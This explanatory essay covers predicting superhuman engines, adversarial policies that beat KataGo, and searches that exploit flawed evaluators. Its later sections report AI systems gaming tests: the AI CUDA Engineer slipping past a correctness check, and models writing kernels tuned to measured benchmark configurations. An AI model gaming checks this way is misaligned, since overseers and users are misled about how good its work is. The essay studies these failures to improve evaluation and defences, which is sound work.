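KataGo's network alone would score about one point in 25,000 games against KataGo with search. The network was trained on vast numbers of the search's decisions, so its training is as relevant to predicting them as any predictor's could be. It still lacks the information that a few hundred simulations provide about the particular position on the board.

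The Elo gap measures the combined cost of the network's wrong moves and doesn't show how many there are.

Networks have become much better at playing without search. A Leela network that Monroe and colleagues described in 2026 is rated 2374 when it simply plays its first choice. They anchored their scale to the ChessBench network's rating of 2299, so the new network is within about 100 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. But the full Leela engine also gained more than 100 points when they put the new network into it, so the moves the network had to predict now came from a stronger search.

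### Can people learn to foresee the moves?

A person can't memorise 15 billion engine scores, but might learn the ideas behind an engine's choices. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity, which they called concepts, that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept only the concepts that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples and that appeared to be missing from human games.

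Four leading grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied similar positions along with AlphaZero's choices and calculations, and finally tried new positions without help. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last stage than in the first.

The experiment suggests that some of an engine's surprising moves follow patterns that an expert can learn, but it didn't measure how large a share such moves make up in ordinary games. This is a more limited claim than the one Tang and colleagues cite the work for, which is that AlphaZero has knowledge beyond what people know but within what they can learn. The experiment had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also chosen ideas that were teachable.

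In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to judge the quality of each move, and counted a move as novel if nobody in their records had played it in the same situation before. After AlphaGo's victories in 2016, professionals played novel moves more often and their decisions improved.

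Some of what looked inhuman in 2016 has therefore become ordinary professional play, and commentators today would be less likely to think a shoulder hit on the fifth line was a mistake. This makes older engines easier to anticipate. It is weaker evidence that current engines are easier to anticipate, because engines have also improved, and Shin and colleagues measured how well people play, not how well they can predict an engine's next move.

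### Which moves the predictors miss

Moves are easiest to predict when there is no good alternative. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured the difference in winning chances between the best and second-best moves in each position. Every network they tested predicted the human's move more accurately as this difference grew. In many positions with a large difference, the one good move was obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

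Many wrong predictions about engines occur at the other extreme, where several moves are about equally good. In one game, the smallest ChessBench network could have forced mate in three moves and instead chose a move that forced mate in five. Both moves fell into the top range of winning chance, so the network could not tell them apart. A predictor that makes this kind of error still knows who is winning. (It can become costly if it happens repeatedly. The network sometimes switched between winning plans for so long that it drew or even lost, until Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.)

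Unfamiliar positions are a more serious problem. Fischer random chess shuffles the starting order of the pieces on each player's back row. The smallest ChessBench network had a rating of 2054 in ordinary games, mostly against other programs, and 1539 in Fischer random. The goal of the game and the rules for moving the pieces are almost unchanged, so a large part of the network's skill at imitating Stockfish must have depended on positions being similar to those it was trained on.

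The most damaging errors are tactical, where a move looks good but a specific reply refutes it. Ruoss and colleagues asked chess masters to review games played by their largest network. The masters found that its choices frequently agreed with Stockfish's and that, in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. In another it favoured giving up a rook for a knight, which Stockfish rated very poorly, but one move later its evaluation agreed with Stockfish's.

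At the measured accuracy, the network would disagree with Stockfish on three moves in ten, or about 12 times in a 40-move game. Going by the masters' judgement, one of those 12 disagreements would be decisive in a typical loss and the others would do little harm. This proportion is only approximate, because the masters discussed selected games and did not assess the harm done by every disagreement.

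Research on the strongest human players supports the same conclusion. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a single-author preprint, starts with the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely. Stockfish scores each move, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In fast games by players rated over 3000, this raised prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and cut the average surprise by 18.5%. At this level, the 16 moves included the one the human played 99.7% of the time. Maia-3 was good at identifying plausible moves but worse at identifying which of them worked.

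In a smaller experiment designed to isolate the effect of Stockfish's scores, Carlson found that they helped most when Maia-3's top move was a tactical mistake and the human had avoided it, reducing the average surprise by 41%. The sample of elite players is small. At least three-quarters of the raw data above 3000 came from accounts run by engines or flagged for breaking the site's rules, and only 105 verified human players remained after he removed those accounts.

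He repeated the experiment in Go, using scores from KataGo. The scores made almost no difference to predictions of amateurs' moves but reduced the surprise of professionals' moves by about 2%. The reduction was about the same for games from 2014–15, before AlphaGo's match with Lee, as for games from 2025, so professionals were already finding these moves by calculation before they had strong engines to learn from.

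Strong engines calculate much further ahead than professionals do, so a predictor that relies on recognising familiar patterns should be even worse at predicting engines' moves than professionals' moves. It will usually be right about recaptures and other obvious replies, and its errors will matter little when several moves are equally good. It is least reliable in sharp positions, where the natural-looking move fails to a reply several moves later and one wrong prediction can lose the game.

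## Can the outcome be predicted when the moves cannot?

The largest ChessBench network fails to predict about three in ten of Stockfish's moves, yet anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a club player. Yudkowsky discussed this kind of predictability in two essays in October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, he distinguished intelligence from randomness. Both produce actions that are hard to predict, but the outcome of an intelligent agent's actions is often easy to predict. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is a strong player if one can't predict his moves.

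Suppose Kasparov plays Mr. G, a grandmaster with no prospect of becoming world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to tell these two levels of skill apart. To guess either player's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, so he would name the same move for both in any given position. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, and this belief is a prediction about the result. He expects that Kasparov is more likely to win than to draw or lose, and the end of the game can prove him wrong.

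His everyday example is a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend offers to drive them to the airport. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of the city. The visitor only has to know that the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the roads.

Vingean uncertainty is Arbital's term for being less sure of a capable agent's actions but more sure of the outcome it will bring about. The uncertainty about actions follows from Vinge's principle, and the greater confidence about the outcome comes from knowing the agent's goal and how good it is at achieving it.

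The result is easier to forecast partly because it contains much less information. A chess game has three possible results, so learning the result removes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of uncertainty. Someone with no idea which moves to expect faces about 4.9 bits of uncertainty per move, or almost 200 bits over 40 moves.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though no intelligence guides it. Another reader replied that the two cases differ in what the forecaster needs to know. One can work out that the ball will reach the bottom from its chances of going left or right at each bumper, but a probability for each of Kasparov's possible moves isn't enough to work out that he will win without also knowing that he is trying to.

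### The RandomBlue argument

Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. The argument goes as follows:

1. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer gives every legal move a probability. Even an observer who knows nothing about chess can do this without being overconfident. If there are 20 legal moves, giving each one 5% guarantees that moves rated at 5% turn up 5% of the time.
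2. RandomBlue chooses its move by drawing at random from the observer's probabilities.
3. At every turn, the observer therefore has exactly the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's.
4. The observer nevertheless expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose to any decent player.

To see how steps 3 and 4 can both be true, write the chance of winning as a sum over the possible moves m:

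P(win) = Σ P(m) × P(win | m)

Both players have the same move probabilities, P(m), but their chances of winning after each move, P(win | m), differ because Deep Blue compares the moves before choosing one. If Deep Blue plays a strange move, its search must have rated that move above every alternative, which is evidence that the move is good, whereas a random draw provides no such evidence.

Suppose the observer expects Deep Blue to play a natural move with 90% probability and a strange one with 10%. In a second case, a random draw with the same probabilities decides this one move, and Deep Blue plays the rest of the game. After a natural move, the observer puts the chance of winning at 70% in both cases. After a strange move, the observer puts it at 85% if Deep Blue chose the move, since it must have had a reason, but at only 20% if the move came from the draw. Before the move, the chance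 of winning is therefore 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 71.5% if Deep Blue chooses and 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 65% if the draw decides.

A difference of 6.5 percentage points on one move adds up over a game, because RandomBlue draws a new move from the observer's probabilities on every turn. If 5% of the probability at each turn is on moves that actually lose, RandomBlue has only a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without playing one.

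In this example, the strange move should worry Deep Blue's opponent because it raises Deep Blue's estimated chance of winning from 71.5% to 85%. The same move should please RandomBlue's opponent because it lowers RandomBlue's estimated chance from 65% to 20%.

All this depends on the observer having limited computing power. The observer gives the strange move a 10% chance because they haven't worked out which move is best, not because Deep Blue chooses at random. An observer with unlimited computing power could run Deep Blue's whole search and give 100% to the move it was going to play. RandomBlue would then always draw that move, so the two players would be identical. Such an observer would also already know the value of every move, so seeing Deep Blue choose one would not change the forecast. Philosophers call this ability logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows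 from what one knows.

### When a surprising move is a mistake

*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) turns the argument into a rule for spectators. A spectator who thinks X is the best move and sees AlphaGo play Y should conclude that X is worse than they thought or that Y is better, not that AlphaGo has made a mistake.

He wrote this after AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. AlphaGo then lost game four after playing some strange moves, and he added a note that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" the post. He now suspected that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand but a few really were stupid. He still thought the rule held for chess engines, which had been far stronger than people for years.

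Kasparov seems to have reasoned as the rule recommends, and it misled him. According to *The Least Expected* (2012), a post on the blog Slightly East of New that draws on published interviews, Deep Blue made an unexpected move during their 1997 match because of a software bug. Kasparov took it for a sign of superior intelligence. His inference was reasonable, since most surprising moves by a strong program are good, but an observer can't use the rule to identify the exceptions.

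### What an observer can forecast

An observer who knows a system's objective can also set a lower limit on how well the system will do. If an ordinary player can find a forced win for the engine, the engine should win too, though perhaps with different moves. Yudkowsky makes this point about strong optimisers in general, but cautions that the observer's plan may contain a flaw.

An observer can also rule out some moves. For example, a strong engine that is trying to win won't allow mate on the next move if it can avoid it. But to rule out a move, the observer must be able to follow the loss all the way to the end, because strong engines play some moves that look bad but aren't. White's promotion to a knight in the 549-move endgame is one such move.

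Useful intermediate steps are harder to forecast. Many different goals require the same steps, an idea known as instrumental convergence, so an observer may be able to predict the steps without knowing the goal. Arbital's example is a giant alien machine containing superconducting cables. Whoever found it could guess that the cables were there to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Such guesses can be wrong, however. Yudkowsky notes that AlphaGo often didn't build up a visible lead early, although people had expected a strong Go program to do so. The player with more territory wins, but a visible lead during the game turned out to be less closely related to the probability of winning than human players had thought.

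### Conditions for a reliable forecast

These forecasts are reliable only if the environment is not so chaotic that small uncertainties quickly grow and make planning useless. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts chess, where it is possible to play much better than people do, with pinball. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it comes back. A machine could beat people at pinball only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

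Chaos is less of an obstacle when the system can keep correcting its course. Another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. The owner can predict the room's temperature because the thermostat responds when it changes, but can't predict when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather. Nobody can predict it more than about ten days ahead, but people can partly control it, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day. An observer should therefore be more confident about the outcome when a system gets frequent feedback than when it has to commit to a long plan.

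The score must also measure what the forecaster wants to predict. Knowing that AlphaGo's objective was to win gave forecasters good reason to bet on it but little basis for predicting its margin of victory, which was not part of that objective.

Finally, the system has to be competent in the situation it is in. The friend driving to the airport, for example, needs to know this city. The usual evidence of a game engine's competence is its record against other players, and its Elo rating turns that record into a forecast for the next game. The rating may be misleading if the next opponent is very different from the earlier ones.

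### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is a good test of this last condition. Its objective is known, and its strength is well established, since it plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the adversary learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. The adversary could make only ordinary moves, but the researchers also let it run KataGo's neural network on any position, without access to the numbers inside the network. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. These predictions were imperfect because they left out KataGo's search, but they were good enough to help the adversary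 find a weakness.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, this adversary lost all 1,000 games it played.

The researchers repeated the training against the corrected program and obtained a second adversary, which used a different method. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't take them.

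This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, without the passing rule, when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It lost less often with more search, but it still lost 82% of 50 games with a million simulations per move and 72% of another 50 with ten million. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move even on expensive home computers.

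The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Here the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Someone predicting from the adversary's results against people would have been almost certain that KataGo would win, but the adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo.

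KataGo's own forecast was no better. In most of the games it lost this way, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost the ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that the estimate stays high even many moves after the position is lost. An engine's high estimate of its chance of winning is therefore weak evidence that it will win from positions unlike those it learned from.

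People could learn the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

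The attack also disproves the forecast that a strong engine won't make moves that visibly lose. A spectator who understood the attack and saw KataGo ignore the threat to its ring would be right to call that a mistake, and would reach the wrong conclusion by following Yudkowsky's rule.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 simulations per move.

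Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this or two other defences could resist new adversaries:

- **Training on attack positions.** They attacked later versions of KataGo, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had been through more than twice as much of the developers' special training.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds.
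- **A different type of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board to each other directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top professionals when it runs 32,768 simulations per move.

New adversaries beat all three. The table gives their results. The 27% figure comes from FAR.AI's summary of the work, *Beyond the Board* (2024).

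| Defended program | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
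| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no apparent benefit. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, so the mistake is hard to explain.

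The other attacks were all variations on the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirmed this for the separately trained adversary and for the attack on the vision transformer. The variations differ in details like the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who can defend against one can easily defend against the others, but KataGo's training against some variations did not carry over to others as easily.

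The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake. If they are right, other programs trained this way could have similar weaknesses, but Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

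The defences partly worked. In the repeated rounds, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained against when it ran 256 simulations per move. More search also cut the separately trained adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. It is therefore reasonable to forecast that a defended program will beat an attack it has trained on, but much riskier to forecast that it will beat the next one, especially if the attacker can practise against a copy of the program.

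In the version published in 2025, Tseng and colleagues still conclude that none of the defences withstands an attacker that adapts to it. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or updating the program while the attacker is still learning. In the repeated rounds of attack and defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Nobody appears to have published a Go program since then that reliably beats newly trained adversaries.

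## What goes wrong when the search finds a solution the designer did not foresee?

KataGo failed at its own objective when it lost to the cyclic attack. A searcher can also do very well by its written objective and still produce something its designers did not want. The searcher handles such a result exactly as it handles a brilliant move. If the evaluator, the program that computes a candidate's score, scores it higher than any earlier candidate, the searcher keeps it. Whether the higher score reflects a better solution or a flaw in the evaluator depends on the intended objective, which the calculation does not include.

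### Two irregular functions

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of surprise in tests of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a large language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores each new version, and the better-scoring programs become the starting points for the next round.

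In one problem, AlphaEvolve searched for a function whose autocorrelation looks as much as possible like a flat-topped block. Autocorrelation here means sliding a mirrored copy of the function across the original and measuring the overlap at each position. A perfect block would score 1, and the best published function scored 0.889. AlphaEvolve eventually reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps, so irregular that it is difficult to plot. The function looks nothing like what a mathematician would draw, but its score is sound because the steps have equal width, which lets a computer calculate the score from a finite list of heights.

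In a closely related problem, the researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. The search always ended with another highly irregular function, which got an impossibly high score because the numerical method estimated its integrals incorrectly.

Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 100 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an area of zero, but the evaluator's estimate is 1.

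The researchers could recognise the false scores because other mathematicians had already proved that no function could score above 0.411 on this problem. The best known function scored about 0.37, so a false score of 0.39 would have looked like a real improvement.

Rejecting every surprising result would also be a mistake. In a third problem, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of numbers made a certain inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs, and it ruled out slightly fewer than they expected. When they inspected its best polynomials, they realised that the shortfall came from their own oversight rather than a weak search. They had required the polynomial's roots to add up to zero and had overlooked a consequence of that condition. They then proposed two new inequalities,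 which another mathematician later proved.

Engineers knew about such surprises long before language models. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used evolutionary search to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart, and the winning design relied on physical quirks of the chip he tested it on. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell later tried to evolve an oscillator and got a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. In the best-known case from a game, an OpenAI agent trained to score points in a boat race circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the course.

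### Why a longer search finds more flaws

Suppose one candidate in a million exploits a bug in the evaluator and outscores every sound solution. If a searcher draws N candidates independently, the chance that at least one of them is an exploit is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

This is 0.1% after a thousand candidates, 63% after a million and over 99.99% after ten million.

A searcher returns only its highest-scoring candidate, so it needs to find a top-scoring exploit only once, even if sound solutions outnumber the exploit by 999,999 to one. A bug that affects one input in a million will therefore almost certainly determine the result of a long search, whereas in ordinary software it would cause trouble about once in a million uses.

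Small trials are unlikely to reveal rare exploits. A designer who inspected a thousand candidates from this search would have a 99.9% chance of finding no exploits. From that result, the designer could conclude with 95% confidence only that exploits make up less than about 0.3% of candidates. That limit is 3,000 times the true rate in this example.

Real searchers build each round of candidates on the high scorers from earlier rounds instead of drawing candidates independently, which can make exploits much easier to find. Suppose an exploit requires two changes to a program, and each has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in any new candidate. Independent sampling has to produce both at once, which takes a million candidates on average. If the first change already raises the score a little, the search keeps it and then needs only the second, so finding the exploit takes about 2,000 candidates.

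Selection can also make a solution harder to find. If the solution needs two changes and the first lowers the score, the search discards that change and may never reach the second. Programs descended from the same few ancestors also tend to resemble each other, so ten million of them may be less varied than ten million drawn independently.

The number of programs is a poor measure of a search's strength. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of programs from its language model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. But in their usual set-up, each program is itself a search method that can try millions of mathematical constructions before its time runs out. A thousand such programs could run a billion constructions through the evaluator. More search generally means more opportunities to find an exploit, but we can't infer the chance of finding one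 from the number of candidate programs.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia graphics processors. The intended objective was a kernel that does the same calculation as PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, in less time. The evaluator checked each kernel's output and measured its speed. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster, including one type of matrix multiplication about 57 times faster.

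Outside analysts failed to confirm the speed-ups. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes Sakana's subsequent statement. The company admitted that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologised to its readers and promised to revise its paper.

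*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a flaw in KernelBench, a standard set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, that could let a kernel pass such a check without doing the computation. KernelBench runs the reference program first and the candidate second, so the candidate may be able to retrieve the reference program's answer instead of computing its own. Its output would be correct, and it would run very fast because it had calculated almost nothing.

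Sakana's researchers later measured how much exploits had inflated their results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times over PyTorch. The average fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

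They also found that more attempts produced higher speed-ups on KernelBench. The score alone isn't enough to tell how much of the increase came from better kernels and how much from better exploits. The team built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and measures time in several ways. The system still reached up to 2.5 times PyTorch's speed on this benchmark, so the search had been capable of real improvements.

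### Kernels that recognise the test

A kernel can also do all the work correctly during the test and still defeat the intended objective. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied this with 22 tasks for Apple's graphics processors, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. He used three models: Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Each run went as follows:

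1. The model received the task description, the best kernel so far, and feedback on an earlier kernel's speed and correctness in a few measured configurations, such as particular problem sizes.
2. It wrote one new kernel.
3. The evaluator ran the kernel in every measured configuration. One wrong output made the score zero. Otherwise, the score was an average of the kernel's speeds, each expressed as a fraction of the fastest the hardware allows.
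4. The new kernel replaced the old one only if its score was higher. The run continued for 10 to 15 rounds.
5. At the end, Gallego tested the final kernel in a held-out configuration that the search had never measured.

The models were not prompted to game the test, and the task descriptions required code that worked for general parameters. In 53 runs, the final kernel beat the starting one by at least 5% in the measured configurations. In the held-out configuration, 16 of these 53 kernels (30%) were either wrong or less than 5% faster than the starting kernel.

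Gallego examined every failure and sorted the causes into four modes, A to D, plus a benign category. The speeds in the table are multiples of the starting kernel's speed.

| Cause | Example | Measured speed | Held-out speed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tuned for the measured settings, neglected elsewhere | Opus, a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14 | 0.90 | 9 |
| B: wrong in settings that the search never ran | Gemini, another proof step | 36.5 | wrong output | 2 |
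| C: written for a held-out setting that had leaked | Gemini, a hash function | 10.4 | 15.7 | none (counted as successes) |
| D: method suited only to the measured data | Gemini, sorting numbers into buckets | 6.87 | 1.02 | 3 |
| Benign: no room to improve | Gemini, a number-theoretic transform | 1.40 | 1.01 | 2 |

He classified 11 of the 16 failures as gaming (modes A and B), three as overfitting and two as benign. He also found four cases of mode C gaming among the apparent successes, bringing the total to 15 of the 53 improvements (28%).

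In the mode A example, the parameter d equalled 2 in every measured configuration. Opus wrote a fast branch for d = 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and a slower general branch for all other values. The held-out test used d = 3. The task description forbade building configuration values into the code as constants, and the kernel met this rule because it read d while running and then chose a branch.

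Mode B can be even harder to notice. One kernel contained a constant that was wrong by 5 units in 2³³ (about 8.6 billion), and the error affected only a branch that the search never ran.

Mode C arose because Gallego accidentally named the held-out configuration in three of the 12 cryptographic task descriptions, and models wrote special branches for it. When he removed this information and repeated the runs, all four of these cases disappeared. In one of them, the held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the starting speed to 0.68 times, which showed that the leak had made a kernel that generalised badly look like a success.

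In the mode D example, the measured data were spread evenly, while the held-out data were heavily skewed towards a few values. The kernel's method worked well only on even data, although the kernel contained no branch that detected the test. In the benign failures, the starting kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit in the held-out configuration, so even a better algorithm could not run noticeably faster.

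"Gaming" is a strong word for some of these. Programmers often write a fast path for the common case, and eight of the nine mode A kernels gave correct answers in the held-out configuration, though they ran slower than the kernel they replaced. One of the nine had no special branch. Opus had rewritten a routine, which doubled the speed in the measured mode. In the held-out mode, the compiler inserted 15 copies of the routine instead of three, the processor ran out of its fastest storage, and the speed fell to 0.34 times the starting speed. Opus did not mention the held-out mode in its written reasoning, so this looks at least as much like an untested side effect as like gaming. Either way, anyone who trusts the score will think the kernel is much better than it is.

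Gallego's percentages are rough because he used one type of chip and ran each combination of task and model once. Even if the 53 improvements were independent, the 95% interval around 30% would run from about 20% to 44%. The study is better evidence that gaming arises without anyone asking for it than of how often it arises. The other 37 improvements did carry over. On one task, models made kernels 4.8 to 27 times faster, even though the held-out test used a different number system.

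### How much testing a score needs

Gallego also derives a limit on how far designers can trust a score that a search has optimised. Suppose the evaluator uses N configurations drawn at random from the range that the designers care about, and the search receives k bits of feedback in total. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − β, no candidate's true average score is more than r below its measured score, where

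r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

With k bits of feedback, the search can take at most 2^k different paths, which together lead to fewer than 2^(k+1) candidates. The guarantee has to cover all these candidates at once, so it weakens as k grows.

If the evaluator reports only whether each new candidate beat the old one, the search receives ten bits over ten rounds. With three configurations and β = 0.05, r is then 1.33B, which is more than the whole range of scores and so guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. Gallego's evaluator reported exact speeds, which he counts as 1,920 bits over ten rounds, so the same guarantee would take about 67,000 configurations.

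This is a worst-case guarantee. In his study, the search measured only a few configurations, yet most of the kernels did carry over to others. But he proves that a search with one bit of feedback per round can inflate its score at about this rate if its programs can recognise which configuration they are running in. Kernels can usually do that, because they have to read the problem size to work.

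The best protection is a held-out test with configurations that models can't predict. Leaving a configuration out of the task description is not always enough. One model wrote a special branch for a standard hash length that was available in public documents. In two other tasks, models tuned their kernels for grid sizes that were powers of two, and the held-out tests exposed this only because they used other sizes, 192 and 1536.

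### Choosing an evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues say the choice of evaluator is critical to the quality of what AlphaEvolve finds. They attribute some of the exploits they saw to evaluators that tested a condition only at sample points when it had to hold everywhere, and others to cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

Exact evaluation is often slower. For one problem, the researchers wrote a fast evaluator that used ordinary rounded arithmetic and a slow one that used exact fractions. A fast evaluator lets the search score more candidates in the same time, which makes it more likely to find a good solution but also more likely to exploit a rounding error. On another problem, they compromised by checking candidates roughly during the search and more finely afterwards.

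Gergely Bérczi, a mathematician and early AlphaEvolve user, found that the scoring rule also has to reward partial progress. He reports in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) that without smoothly graded scores, the search tended to stall or exploit loopholes. He ran about ten shorter experiments on each problem rather than one long one, partly to close loopholes between runs. His evaluators also randomly relabelled each test problem several times and typically counted the worst or nearly the worst result, so that a program could not score well by relying on arbitrary labels.

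Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of guidance for AlphaEvolve users, lists three risks and suggests remedies:

| Risk | What the search does | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy scoring | Raises one part of a combined score and ignores the rest | Give that part less weight |
| Ignored penalties | Breaks a constraint because doing so gains more than the penalty costs | Raise the penalty substantially, and if necessary state in the task description that such solutions are invalid |
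| Exploited evaluator | Finds inputs that produce falsely high scores, for example through rounding or leaked test data | Fix the random seeds, and test the winners on held-out data |

The second risk is that breaking a constraint may gain more points than the penalty takes away. If a violation adds 30 points to the score and the penalty is 20, the search gains 10 points by breaking the constraint. Raising the penalty to 40 would make it lose 10 points instead. The designers have to know roughly how much a violation can gain, which they often learn only from watching the search. According to the guidance, getting the weights right for the first risk should take two or three trial runs.

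Written prohibitions seem less reliable than penalties, because Opus's kernel satisfied the rule against constants while defeating its purpose. Fixing the random seeds makes scores comparable, but every candidate is then tested on the same inputs and can be tuned to them, which makes the held-out test more important.

Google Cloud also recommends that users keep the scoring code hidden from the language model, run each program twice to check that the output stays the same, and distrust any program that finishes within microseconds, since it has probably stored the answer in advance. These checks are easy and sensible, but each targets a trick that somebody already knows about.

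### Are these just ordinary bugs?

One could argue that all these flaws are ordinary software bugs, which engineers find and fix. Sakana took this position in its statement, where it reported that it had made its evaluator more robust and closed many of the loopholes.

Some evaluators can be made almost impossible to exploit. For example, one of AlphaEvolve's problems was to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 up to some limit. A short program can check all the differences exactly, so no solution can gain from rounding or untested cases. The program may have bugs at first, but its programmers can realistically hope to fix them all. Checking a formal proof offers similar certainty. A kernel's evaluator is less secure because nobody can test every input that users might supply.

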